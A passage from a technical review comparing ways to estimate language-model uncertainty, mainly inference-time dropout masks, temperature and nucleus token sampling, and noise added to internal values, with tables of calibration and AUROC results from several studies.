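If d is the same for every question, all the scores shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. A calibration curve fitted on questions with known answers would then correct the shrinkage. But d probably varies, because a long answer gives the masks more chances to cause an error. For example, an easy problem with a long solution might have a = 1 and d = 0.4, while a harder question with a short answer might have a = 0.7 and d = 0.05. The measured agreement would be 0.60 for the easy problem and 0.67 for the harder question, so the easy problem would look more uncertain.

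Lowering the dropout rate reduces the damage but can leave too little disagreement to measure. Suppose masks change the answer in 1% of runs on one question and 0.1% on another. Ten runs will be unanimous 90% of the time on the first and 99% on the second, so the vote will rarely differ between them. Any range of useful dropout rates may be narrow, as Ledda and colleagues argue for other networks, and users have to find it separately for each model and probably for each kind of question.

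Dropout masks could still work as a rough stress test for a model trained without dropout, because answers with a much higher probability than the alternatives are harder to change and more often right. These models weren't trained with added noise either, yet adding it improved error detection in the same paper, so a disturbance can be useful even if it was absent from training.

### Tests on models with 8 billion weights

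There is very little evidence on dropout used only at inference in models with 7 billion weights or more. Some results labeled MC dropout don't test this. For example, the "MC-Dropout" baseline that Chun and colleagues used for language models masks only the input to a LoRA adapter. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, treats the lack of dropout in training as a reason to look for other methods.

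The fullest test is by Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They used three models with 8 billion weights and two smaller ones on three sets of maths problems:

1. Generate a solution with dropout off, and keep its text fixed.
2. Run the model over that text several times with dropout on, and record the probabilities it gives at each token of the final answer.
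3. Compute the mutual information between token and mask, which rises as the masks disagree.
4. Subtract it from 1, set any negative result to zero, and average over the answer's tokens to get a confidence.

They tried three dropout rates on 100 questions for each model and problem set. The table gives the calibration errors for the three larger models on GSM8K and on GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. The accuracy comes from separate test questions:

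| Model and problems | Accuracy | Error at p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | .159 | .510 | .576 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | .308 | .143 | .141 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | .121 | .412 | .444 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | .413 | .349 | .187 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | .044 | .119 | .335 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | .151 | .067 | .244 |

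Raising the dropout rate from 0.10 to 0.15 more than tripled Llama's calibration error on GSM8K and halved it on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues suggest that harder problems may need stronger masking to bring out useful variation. A simpler explanation is that a higher dropout rate lowers average confidence. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) confirms that this kind of mutual information rises with the dropout rate, and confidence here falls as mutual information rises. Llama gets about 82% of GSM8K problems right, so an error of .510 has to come mostly from confidence that is far too low, around 0.3 on average. The same low confidence would nearly match Llama's accuracy on GSMHard, which is 35%.

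With the chosen dropout rates, dropout had the lowest calibration error of six methods on the GSMHard test questions for every model. But a low calibration error does not show that a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is a stricter check. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy A, gives a Brier score of A(1 − A), which is .145 for Llama on GSM8K. Dropout did worse than this, at .182, while the average token probability from the original run, which takes no extra computation, did better, at .131.

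Across all 15 combinations of model and problem set, dropout beat the constant guess only twice, both times with Qwen3-8B. The constant guess requires knowing the model's accuracy, but the 100 labelled questions used to choose the dropout rate would also give a fair estimate of it. A method with a poor Brier score can still rank correct answers above wrong ones fairly well. AUROC measures this ranking, but Ma and colleagues don't report it for dropout.

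They did fit a rising curve to each score using labelled questions, which removes most of the advantage dropout gets from choosing a rate. After this fitting, the calibration error for Llama on GSMHard fell to .055 for the average token probability but only to .122 for dropout.

The design also makes it hard to rule out damage from the masks. A written solution usually states its result before the final line repeats it, so at the answer tokens the model mostly has to copy a number. If masks make the model uncertain at that point, the cause may be the masks more than the difficulty of the problem. The experiment shows that masks can change the probabilities the model assigns to the answer tokens, but it doesn't measure how often they would change the answer itself, because the solution stays fixed and there are no alternative answers to vote on.

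*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) uses dropout at inference differently, to choose which updates to skip when training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It skips an update when dropout masks show that the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. During these checks, the method sets the dropout rate in the attention layers to 0.1, even in models that normally have no dropout. The researchers report that skipping these updates improved several existing training methods, with teachers of up to 9 billion weights.

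That is indirect evidence that the signal is useful. The direct check is much weaker. In 500 texts, three passes with random masks always gave a mutual information above zero, averaging 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. Random masks will almost always change the probabilities a little, so a result above zero does not show that the changes predict mistakes. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, so it does not represent the models for which the method is most in doubt.

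### Randomness within a single pass

Repeated runs are slow, and Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUE*, try to imitate them with one. Their method relies on the observation that neighbouring layers in the middle and upper part of a large language model often hold similar vectors:

1. Run the model once, without masks, and save the vectors from a range of similar layers at each token.
2. Mix them with random weights that add up to 1, drawing separate weights for each position in the vector.
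3. Repeat the mixing, for example ten times, and pass each mixture through the final layer to get token probabilities.
4. Measure the uncertainty at each token from these samples.
5. Use a small additional network to turn the sequence of token uncertainties into one score for the answer.

Only the mixing and the final layer have to run ten times. Gao and colleagues offer a proof that the samples approach those of Monte Carlo dropout as the layers become identical and the random weights become equal. But in that limit every mixture is the same, so the samples have no spread. The proof can therefore support only a match between the averages, while an uncertainty score needs the amounts of disagreement to match.

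They tested the method on eight models with 7 to 70 billion weights and five sets of questions. The table compares its AUROC with that of semantic entropy, averaged over the eight models:

| Questions | FLUE | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 77.5% | 75.1% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 77.0% | 86.9% |
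| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7% | 86.7% |

FLUE and semantic entropy perform similarly overall, but FLUE is much faster. On a sample of SQuAD questions with Llama 2 7B, it took 15 minutes, compared with 76 minutes for semantic entropy with ten answers per question. But FLUE's results vary more between models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the test, its average AUROC over the five sets was 64%, compared with 81% for semantic entropy.

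The comparison includes no runs with actual dropout, so it does not test how well dropout masks would have worked. Some of FLUE's accuracy may also come from the additional network in step 5, which could learn patterns in the token uncertainties that are largely unrelated to the random mixing. FLUE scores a single answer without generating alternatives, so it produces no vote.

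## What does disagreement under temperature and nucleus sampling measure?

Token sampling also works with language models trained without dropout. The weights stay the same in every run, and the answers differ only because the program draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Each run is therefore a draw from one fixed distribution over answers. The probability of a final answer a is the total probability of all the texts that lead to it:

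P(a) = Σ P(text), over every text whose final answer is a

With more runs, vote agreement approaches P(a) for the most common answer.

If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, one pass gives P(a) and sampling is unnecessary. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the token's probability times the number of runs is the expected number of votes. For a long solution, there are too many possible texts to sum their probabilities, so sampling is the practical way to estimate P(a).

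Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that nothing in the training objective refers to the world, so a high P(a) means that a is typical text, but not necessarily true. If 70% of the pages about a poet give one birth year and 30% give another, a model that has learned those pages perfectly will split its votes 70–30, whichever year is right.

### How the settings change the vote

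P(a) depends on the temperature and the nucleus threshold as well as the model. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, lowering T from 2 to 0.5 raises the top token's chance from 51% to 87%. When there are only two possible tokens, the long-run agreement is

agreement = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/T))

where the lead is the gap between the two logits. A larger lead gives higher agreement at any temperature, so changing T changes the scores but not the order of the questions. Calibration changes, while AUROC stays the same if there are enough runs.

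With three or more possible answers, the order can change too. Here are two questions with one-token answers:

| Question | Probabilities at T = 1 | Agreement at T = 1 | Agreement at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong rival | 50%, 45%, 5% | 50% | 55% |
| Many weak rivals | 45%, and 5% for each of eleven others | 45% | 88% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This nearly eliminates the eleven weak rivals but barely affects the strong one. The question with lower agreement at T = 1 therefore has much higher agreement than the other at T = 0.5.

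A nucleus cut has a more abrupt effect than temperature. At a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 90% is the only one kept, so every run picks it. A choice the model makes with 91% probability then looks as certain as one it makes with 99.99%. The cut can also remove the right answer. If that answer starts with a token that has a 4% probability, and more likely tokens together already reach the threshold, it gets no votes however many runs there are.

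These effects compound over a long answer. Suppose there are two candidate tokens at every step, and the leading one has a probability of 99% at T = 1:

| Setting | Leading token at one step | At all of 10 steps | At all of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| T = 1 | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| T = 2 | 90.9% | 38.4% | 0.007% |
| T = 1, nucleus 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

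Most steps in a real solution affect only the wording. If ten steps decide the final answer, and choosing a different token at any of them changes it, agreement ranges from 38% to 100% for the same model and question, depending on the sampling settings. Programs usually apply the temperature before the nucleus cutoff, so at T = 2 a nucleus of 0.95 would keep both tokens.

### Token sampling as noise on the logits

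There is another way to describe the random draw, which makes it easier to compare with dropout. Add a random number to every logit and take the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, so gᵢ follows a Gumbel distribution. This Gumbel-max trick selects each token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature T. The program must draw new noise for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

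*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains why the trick works using the example of people arriving at a poster presentation. If eight students and two professors arrive per hour on average, at random and independently, the first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/10. The same reasoning applies to tokens if each arrives at a rate of e^z, where z is its logit. For logits 2, 1 and 0, the rates are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so token A, with logit 2, arrives first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%, which is its softmax probability. The negative logarithm of a token's arrival time equals its logit plus Gumbel noise, so the token that arrives first is the one with the highest sum.

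Suppose the noise for A, B and C is 0.1, 1.6 and −0.4. At T = 1 the totals are 2.1, 2.6 and −0.4, so B is sampled. At T = 0.5 the same noise counts half as much, so the totals are 2.05, 1.8 and −0.2, and A is sampled. Nucleus sampling also picks the token with the highest total, but only from the tokens it keeps.

The noise on each logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28 × T for every question, whereas the shifts caused by dropout masks depend on the network and the input. For a one-token answer, agreement under token sampling therefore contains no information beyond the logits from a single pass. Agreement on longer answers can contain more, because different early tokens lead the model into different continuations, each with new logits.

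The noise is also separate from the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise used to generate one text, changes the prompt and replays the same noise on the new logits. The new text differs only because the prompt changed.

### Does token sampling capture only data uncertainty?

Many researchers say that disagreement among repeated answers to the same prompt measures data uncertainty. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), for example, uses repeated answers for this purpose and reworded prompts to capture model uncertainty.

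The argument comes from the entropy formula used earlier for masks, which defines model uncertainty as the total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. With only one network, the two terms are equal, so the difference is zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes that this zero follows from the formula's structure. It would also be zero for an untrained model, so it can't be evidence that the model's knowledge is complete.

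Sampled answers can vary because a model lacks knowledge, even when a question has only one correct answer. Training penalises a model by −ln(probability of the actual next token), so a model that doesn't know the answer minimises its expected penalty by spreading probability across the candidates. Suppose a model can't distinguish ten minor poets, each born in a different year. Its expected penalty is lowest when it gives each of the ten years a probability of 10%, so its sampled answers for any one poet's birth year will vary.

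*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a coin. A model may give heads a probability of 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it hasn't learned which way the coin is biased.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, put this into an equation. For a calibrated model,

average entropy of its predictions = data uncertainty + information in the context that the model fails to use

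A model's entropy is 0.693 nats if every coin is fair, and also if half of all coins always land heads, the other half always land tails, and the model can't tell them apart. Missing knowledge accounts for none of the uncertainty in the first case and all of it in the second. In an extreme case, a model ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language. It is calibrated and has one set of weights, so the entropy formula would classify all its uncertainty as data uncertainty, even though it has learned almost nothing.

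The equation requires calibrated predictions, and next-token predictions seem roughly calibrated before post-training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 versions of openly available models, the loss on new text improved by less than 0.34%. They also point out that using several networks only partly solves the problem. Uncertainty due to gaps in what all the networks have learned stays in their average entropy, where the formula counts it as data uncertainty.

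So the common statement is true only if "data uncertainty" means whatever spread remains once the weights are fixed. Here the term means spread in the right answers themselves, and under that definition the statement is false because token sampling mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

### When the mixture can be read

A question with only one right answer has no data uncertainty. Disagreement then comes from missing knowledge, conflicting training text or the sampling settings. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show that the spread of the model's answers must be informative in this case. They define model uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution. With one right answer, this equals −ln(probability of the right answer). If the model's most likely answer has a probability of only 40%, the right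 answer can't have more than that, so model uncertainty is at least 0.92.

That guarantee no longer holds when there are several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on the model's answer probabilities can then separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Whatever probabilities the model gives to K answers, the right answers might be distributed in exactly that way, in which case model uncertainty is zero. But with the same probabilities, the only right answer might be the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so model uncertainty would be at least ln K.

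They tested this with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. TriviaQA has one right answer per question. For two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, they estimated the true distribution by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer with the subject of the question. For "one princess in *Frozen*", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. The table shows how often semantic entropy correctly identified which of two questions had the higher model uncertainty, with 50% as chance. "Base" models have had only pretraining, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions:

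| Model | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | MAQA, base | MAQA, instruct | AmbigQA, base | AmbigQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 84% | 52% | 54% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91% | 76% | 55% | 53% | 66% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 87% | 73% | 59% | 55% | 67% | 57% |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the questions worse than chance. This makes sense because a model that gives only one answer to a question with many right ones is far from the true distribution. Measuring mutual information across three different language models didn't help either, scoring 85–87% on TriviaQA but only 50–51% on MAQA.

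These results look worse under this definition than they would to someone who only wants a correct answer. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never be wrong, but its divergence from the 67–33 split would be infinite because it assigns Anna zero probability. Frequency on Wikipedia is also a debatable standard for how often a model should name each princess. The experiment shows that semantic entropy doesn't indicate whether a model matches the distribution of correct answers, which is a stricter test than whether its answer is correct.

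### Attempts to separate the two kinds

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) designed a method for questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues describe it as checking whether a model's answers withstand misleading information in the prompt. In their tests, it did little better than semantic entropy, scoring 53–60% on MAQA and 56–66% on AmbigQA. They say this is because the method's assumptions about how models handle conflicting information do not hold in practice.

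Johnson and colleagues change the training instead. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already knows the true distribution, the first answer tells it nothing new. If the first answer changes its prediction, it was missing something. For an answer y, they measure

V(y) = P(y) × [P(y again, after seeing y) − P(y)]

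For a fair coin, seeing heads once leaves the chance of another head at 50%, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Now suppose the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chance, and the model has no information about which. Seeing heads once raises the chance of another head to 82%, so V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The square root of V is 0.4, which is the difference between the model's initial 50% and the true 90% or 10%. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared error in the model's probability when its predictions about pairs are calibrated.

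The method gave better estimates than existing techniques in experiments on ambiguous images, an artificial language task and a simulated navigation task. Applying it to a general language model would require many questions with at least two independent answers each, which ordinary text rarely provides. The method also can't extract these estimates from a model already trained on single answers.

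A third approach is to count the different interpretations of a question before looking at the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) does this for questions with ambiguous wording. Earlier methods generate several clarifications of the question and measure how much the answers to them differ. That can miss ambiguity, because two readings may have the same answer. It can also exaggerate ambiguity when the model doesn't know the answer to one clear reading, which the paper calls "epistemic leakage". Counting interpretations avoids both problems, but it doesn't help with a clear question that has many right answers, such as "name a city in France".

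### What preference and reinforcement training do to the spread

Pretraining gives a model a reason to spread its probability when it doesn't know. Later training that rewards good answers can take that reason away. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward of a model trained on human preferences gives

probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(reward/λ)

The same formula describes the ideal result of reinforcement training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, with λ as the penalty's strength. Suppose a model can't tell whether A or B is right on a certain type of question. It gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each is right that often. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. At λ = 0.05, training multiplies the odds on A by e⁴, or about 55, and A's probability rises to almost 99%.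 The model is still right only about 60% of the time, but its sampled answers now nearly always agree.

Training can also narrow the spread among answers that are equally correct. If people slightly prefer one answer's style and its reward is 0.1 higher as a result, the same penalty turns a 50–50 split into 88–12. Real training usually stops short of this ideal result, and a stronger penalty preserves more of the original spread, but rewards still concentrate probability on the answers that score best. Agreement is then a weaker measure of how unsure the original model was.

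The comparison of base and instruct models above is consistent with this for Gemma and Qwen, whose TriviaQA scores fell by 15 and 14 points, but not for Llama, whose score rose by four. These scores measure how well semantic entropy ranks questions, not how widely the answers vary. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference or reinforcement training, because instruct models go through several kinds of training.

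### Evidence on the choice of temperature

Vote agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the temperature is near zero, because almost every vote is unanimous, or when it is very high, because nearly every answer is different. The useful range in between depends on the model and the task. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy with Falcon-40B worked best at T = 0.6 on trivia but at T = 0.3 on simple maths problems. With the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature for the same trivia questions was 1.0.

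Their solution is to use a different temperature for each answer. They tested four models with 7 to 40 billion weights on four sets of questions, with up to 1,000 questions from each. For every question they generated five answers, one at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, in random order. They used a sixth answer, generated at T = 0.1, to decide whether the model counted as right.

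The researchers compared this mixture with three kinds of fixed temperature: the one that turned out best on the test questions, the one that had worked best on other models and question sets, and one picked at random. The table gives the AUROC for semantic entropy based on vote counts, including the average over all 16 combinations of model and question set:

| Model and questions | Best in hindsight | Mixture | Best elsewhere | Random |
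|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, simple maths | 74.6% | 75.0% | 62.6% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 81.4% | 75.3% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 81.3% | 77.5% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 75.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

Across all the uncertainty scores tested, the mixture was on average 3.77% below the best temperature in hindsight, compared with 5.34% for the temperature that had worked best elsewhere and 5.85% for a random one. It beat the temperature chosen elsewhere in 63% of comparisons and the random one in 72%. Cecere and colleagues describe the mixture as statistically on a par with the best temperature, meaning that the differences were within the margins of error. The best temperature also has an unfair advantage because the researchers chose it using the test questions.

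A plausible reason for the gain is that the mixture roughly measures how much noise an answer withstands. An answer that still appears at T = 1 usually has a larger lead than one that appears only at low temperatures. The mixture didn't help a score that relies less on counting variation, in which the model sees the sampled answers and then judges whether an answer is true. With that score, the mixture did worse than a random fixed temperature in 10 of 12 cases.

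A larger experiment from November 2026, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found less reason to mix temperatures, but it had a different purpose. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured coverage, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. They tested four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, competition maths and questions about what people believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

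On nearly every question, the model was either right at T = 0, with a success rate that fell as the temperature rose, or wrong at T = 0, with a success rate that rose to a single peak before falling. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Its advantage was much smaller when the fixed temperature was chosen separately for each K. An even mixture of the temperatures did slightly worse than a well-chosen fixed temperature.

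A drawback of mixing temperatures is that each question gets fewer runs at the temperature that suits it. Suppose two hard questions each have a 2% success rate at their own best temperature, 1.2% at a compromise between the two, and practically none at the other question's best. With 100 runs per question, splitting the runs evenly between the two best temperatures solves each question 64% of the time, while running all 100 at the compromise solves each 70% of the time. Orly and colleagues show that, for hard questions like these, splitting works better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise.

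The two experiments are compatible because they measure different things. Coverage counts a question as solved if any sampled answer is right, while an uncertainty score has to indicate whether the most common answer is right. In both experiments, a tuned fixed temperature could work well, so mixing temperatures is most useful when there are no labelled questions for tuning.

### Evidence on the nucleus threshold

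Cecere and colleagues varied only the temperature and left the nucleus threshold for future work. Other papers use different settings without comparing them. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) samples with a nucleus cut to keep the answers coherent, while *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a temperature of 1 and no nucleus cut, but samples from only the 20 most likely tokens. Agreement scores from these two setups aren't directly comparable, because each removes a different part of the distribution.

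*Top-b* (2026) provides indirect evidence from another way of cutting off unlikely tokens. It keeps fewer tokens when the model's probabilities are concentrated and more when they are spread out. On school maths and graduate-level science questions, this reduced the entropy and variance of the generated text while accuracy remained competitive. A cutoff can thus make a model's answers more alike without making them much more accurate, so a calibration curve fitted under one cutoff may be wrong under another.

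The size of the nucleus can also serve as an uncertainty score. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* counts the tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.95, and a larger count means more uncertainty. In the toy vocabulary, the count is three at T = 1 and two at T = 0.5. This score needs only one pass, but like agreement, it depends on the temperature.

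## Does masking weights estimate uncertainty better than sampling tokens?

Tests so far do not show that masking does better. In the broadest direct comparison, dropout was worse than token sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly better than chance. A related method, adding small random numbers to a model's internal values while also sampling tokens, has done better. Like dropout, this method changes the network and not just the choice of token, so its results are the best evidence on whether changing the network can reveal errors that token sampling misses.

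### What each method changes, and for how long

The methods differ in what one random draw changes and in how long it lasts:

| Method | What the draw changes | How long one draw lasts | What the user has to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The choice of a token | One token | Temperature, nucleus threshold |
| Dropout | Which units are on | One token or a whole answer | Dropout rate, layers, when to redraw |
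| Noise on internal values | The values that layers pass on | Usually a whole answer | Noise size, layers |
| Noise on the weights | All the weights, or those in some layers | As long as the user keeps the changed copy | Noise size, layers |
| Fixed logit bias | The preference for each token in the vocabulary | As long as the user keeps the bias | Noise size |

How long a draw lasts can decide the vote even if the noise has the same size. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which a model writes two tokens, each either A or B. A leads by 0.4 at the first step, B leads by 0.4 at the second, and the right answer is AB. The program adds Gumbel noise to the logits, which is equivalent to token sampling at T = 1 if the noise is new at each step, and picks the token with the higher total:

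| Noise | AB (right) | AA | BB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New at each step | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Same at both steps | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

With new noise at each step, AB gets the most votes. If the noise stays the same, a draw that favours A by more than 0.4 picks A twice, and AB gets fewer votes than either AA or BB. If A instead leads by 0.4 at both steps and AA is right, keeping the noise helps, raising AA's share from 36% to 60%. A dropout mask that stays fixed for a whole answer is less rigid than fixed noise. Different units matter at different steps, so the same mask can favour A at one step and B at the next.

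Someone can also save a mask's random seed, test the mask on questions with known answers, and reuse it if it does well. Dufour and colleagues prove that such selection cannot help when the noise is new for every question, because a draw's past results then carry no information about the next one. Ordinary token sampling uses new noise for every question, so this kind of selection cannot improve it.

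Token sampling is easier to tune. For a one-token answer, the user can calculate the agreement at every temperature from a single pass, whereas masking needs new runs for each dropout rate or choice of layers. Masking also requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a model that is available only as an online service.

### The cost of ten runs

Generating ten answers with different masks can take much more computation than sampling ten answers without masks. For sampled answers, the program can process the prompt once and reuse the intermediate results, because the prompt and the network stay the same. Each mask changes those results, so the program has to process the prompt again for each masked run.

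Let P be the number of tokens in the prompt, L the number in each answer and K the number of runs. Counting how many tokens pass through the whole network, the costs are

token sampling: P + K × L

masks in all layers: K × (P + L)

If the masks start only above a share f of the layers, the runs can still share the prompt's results from the layers below:

masks in the upper layers: f × P + K × (1 − f) × P + K × L

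For ten runs, this gives:

| Prompt and answer | Token sampling | Masks in the top third of the layers | Masks in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token prompt, 200-token answers | 4,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 100-token prompt, 500-token answers | 5,100 | 5,400 | 6,000 |

Masking all the layers takes 5.5 times as much computation as token sampling when the document is long and the answers are short, but only 18% more when a maths problem is short and its solutions are long. The difference in waiting time is smaller, because a program can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write an answer one token at a time.

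Leaving the prompt unmasked removes the extra computation. You et al. did this with their latent reasoning models. But every run then starts from the same representation of the question, so the vote cannot show whether that representation was fragile.

Changing the weights is less convenient than masking units. A program can process several runs in one batch and give each its own unit mask or its own noise on the internal values. But Liu and colleagues, who ran the 1% dropout test described earlier, point out that runs with different weights each need a separate pass. DropConnect has the same problem. When Liu and colleagues added noise to internal values instead, they noticed no extra delay. This result doesn't show how much time token sampling could save by sharing the prompt.

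### Dropout compared with sampled answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, compared dropout with several other confidence scores on seven open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models reasoned step by step on six sets of questions in four subjects. The table gives the AUROC for each subject, averaged over the models:

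| Subject | Dropout | Sampled answers | Entropy from one pass | Path through the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning | 50.1% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge | 51.0% | 52.9% | 54.9% | 63.9% |
| Reading | 53.7% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 65.0% |

The score for sampled answers is the length-normalised entropy,

−(1/K) Σₖ (1/Lₖ) ln P(answer k)

where Lₖ is the number of tokens in answer k. It is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens of its own sampled answers, and dividing by the length keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. It uses probabilities and does not count votes, so the table is not a direct test of vote agreement.

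Dropout scored lower than sampled answers in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, and lower than the entropy from one ordinary pass in 27. On average, repeated token sampling did not beat the single-pass entropy in any of the four subjects either. So the extra runs brought little benefit with either kind of randomness, at least with these scores.

The last column comes from the method that Wang and colleagues propose. It averages the vectors of all the answer's tokens at each layer and tracks how this average changes between layers. In their tests, the average tended to move farther and change direction less between layers when the answer was right, with both measured relative to the total change from the first layer to the last. The calculation takes about a thousandth of a second once the model has produced the answer. Generating another answer to a GSM8K problem with Llama-3-8B,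 by masking weights or sampling tokens, takes about 12.6 seconds more unless the runs go in parallel.

The results in the dropout column are not conclusive. Developers usually pretrain models of this kind without dropout, and researchers who propose a new method have little reason to put much effort into tuning an old one's dropout rate and masked layers. But the scores are low across models from three families and at both 7 and 70 billion weights, so one badly matched model cannot explain them.

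Dropout should have a better chance of outperforming sampling in models with an adapter trained with dropout. The comparisons described earlier mostly used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how the two methods compare on long answers.

### Adding noise to token sampling

Liu and colleagues tested whether a change inside the network adds anything to token sampling. Their procedure for one question is:

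1. Draw a random number between 0 and α for each position in the vectors of the feed-forward parts.
2. Add these numbers in roughly the top third of the layers, and keep them the same for the whole answer.
3. Sample the answer's tokens at T = 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers until there are ten answers.
5. Compute the vote entropy.

A question counts as an error if the majority answer is wrong. They tested six models with about 2 to 13 billion weights on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent with token sampling alone, followed by the AUROC with token sampling and noise:

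| Model | GSM8K (maths) | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.53 → 82.70 | 70.72 → 72.83 | 77.40 → 78.49 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.85 → 78.50 | 76.52 → 79.55 | 75.86 → 77.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

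The noise helped in all 18 cases, but by very different amounts. The highest score was 82.70%, for Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. The largest gain was 6.65 points, for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, but the same model gained almost nothing on TriviaQA. The average gain was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CommonsenseQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over the steps of a long solution, which would explain why short trivia answers benefit least.

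Part of the gain may come from unequal tuning. They chose α from six values for each combination of model and question set, using separate validation questions, but kept the temperature at 0.5 throughout. In the temperature experiment by Cecere and colleagues, the temperature that turned out best beat a randomly chosen one by 4.5 points on average, more than the 2.6-point average gain from noise here. The two studies used different models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much tuning can matter.

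With Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise barely helped, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did help. But the gain from noise was smaller when the researchers tuned it less finely. For Llama 3.2 3B, setting the noise size once, relative to the size of the model's internal values, raised the AUROC on GSM8K by 3.4 points to 79.94%, compared with 6.2 points to 82.70% with finer tuning.

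Liu and colleagues also measured the two kinds of randomness separately. For each GSM8K problem, they computed the vote entropy of ten greedy answers with noise and of ten answers sampled at T = 0.5 without noise. Across problems, the correlation was 0.58, which they take as a sign that the two entropies capture different kinds of uncertainty.

A correlation of 0.58 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the entropy, and errors in both estimates pull the correlation down:

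measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

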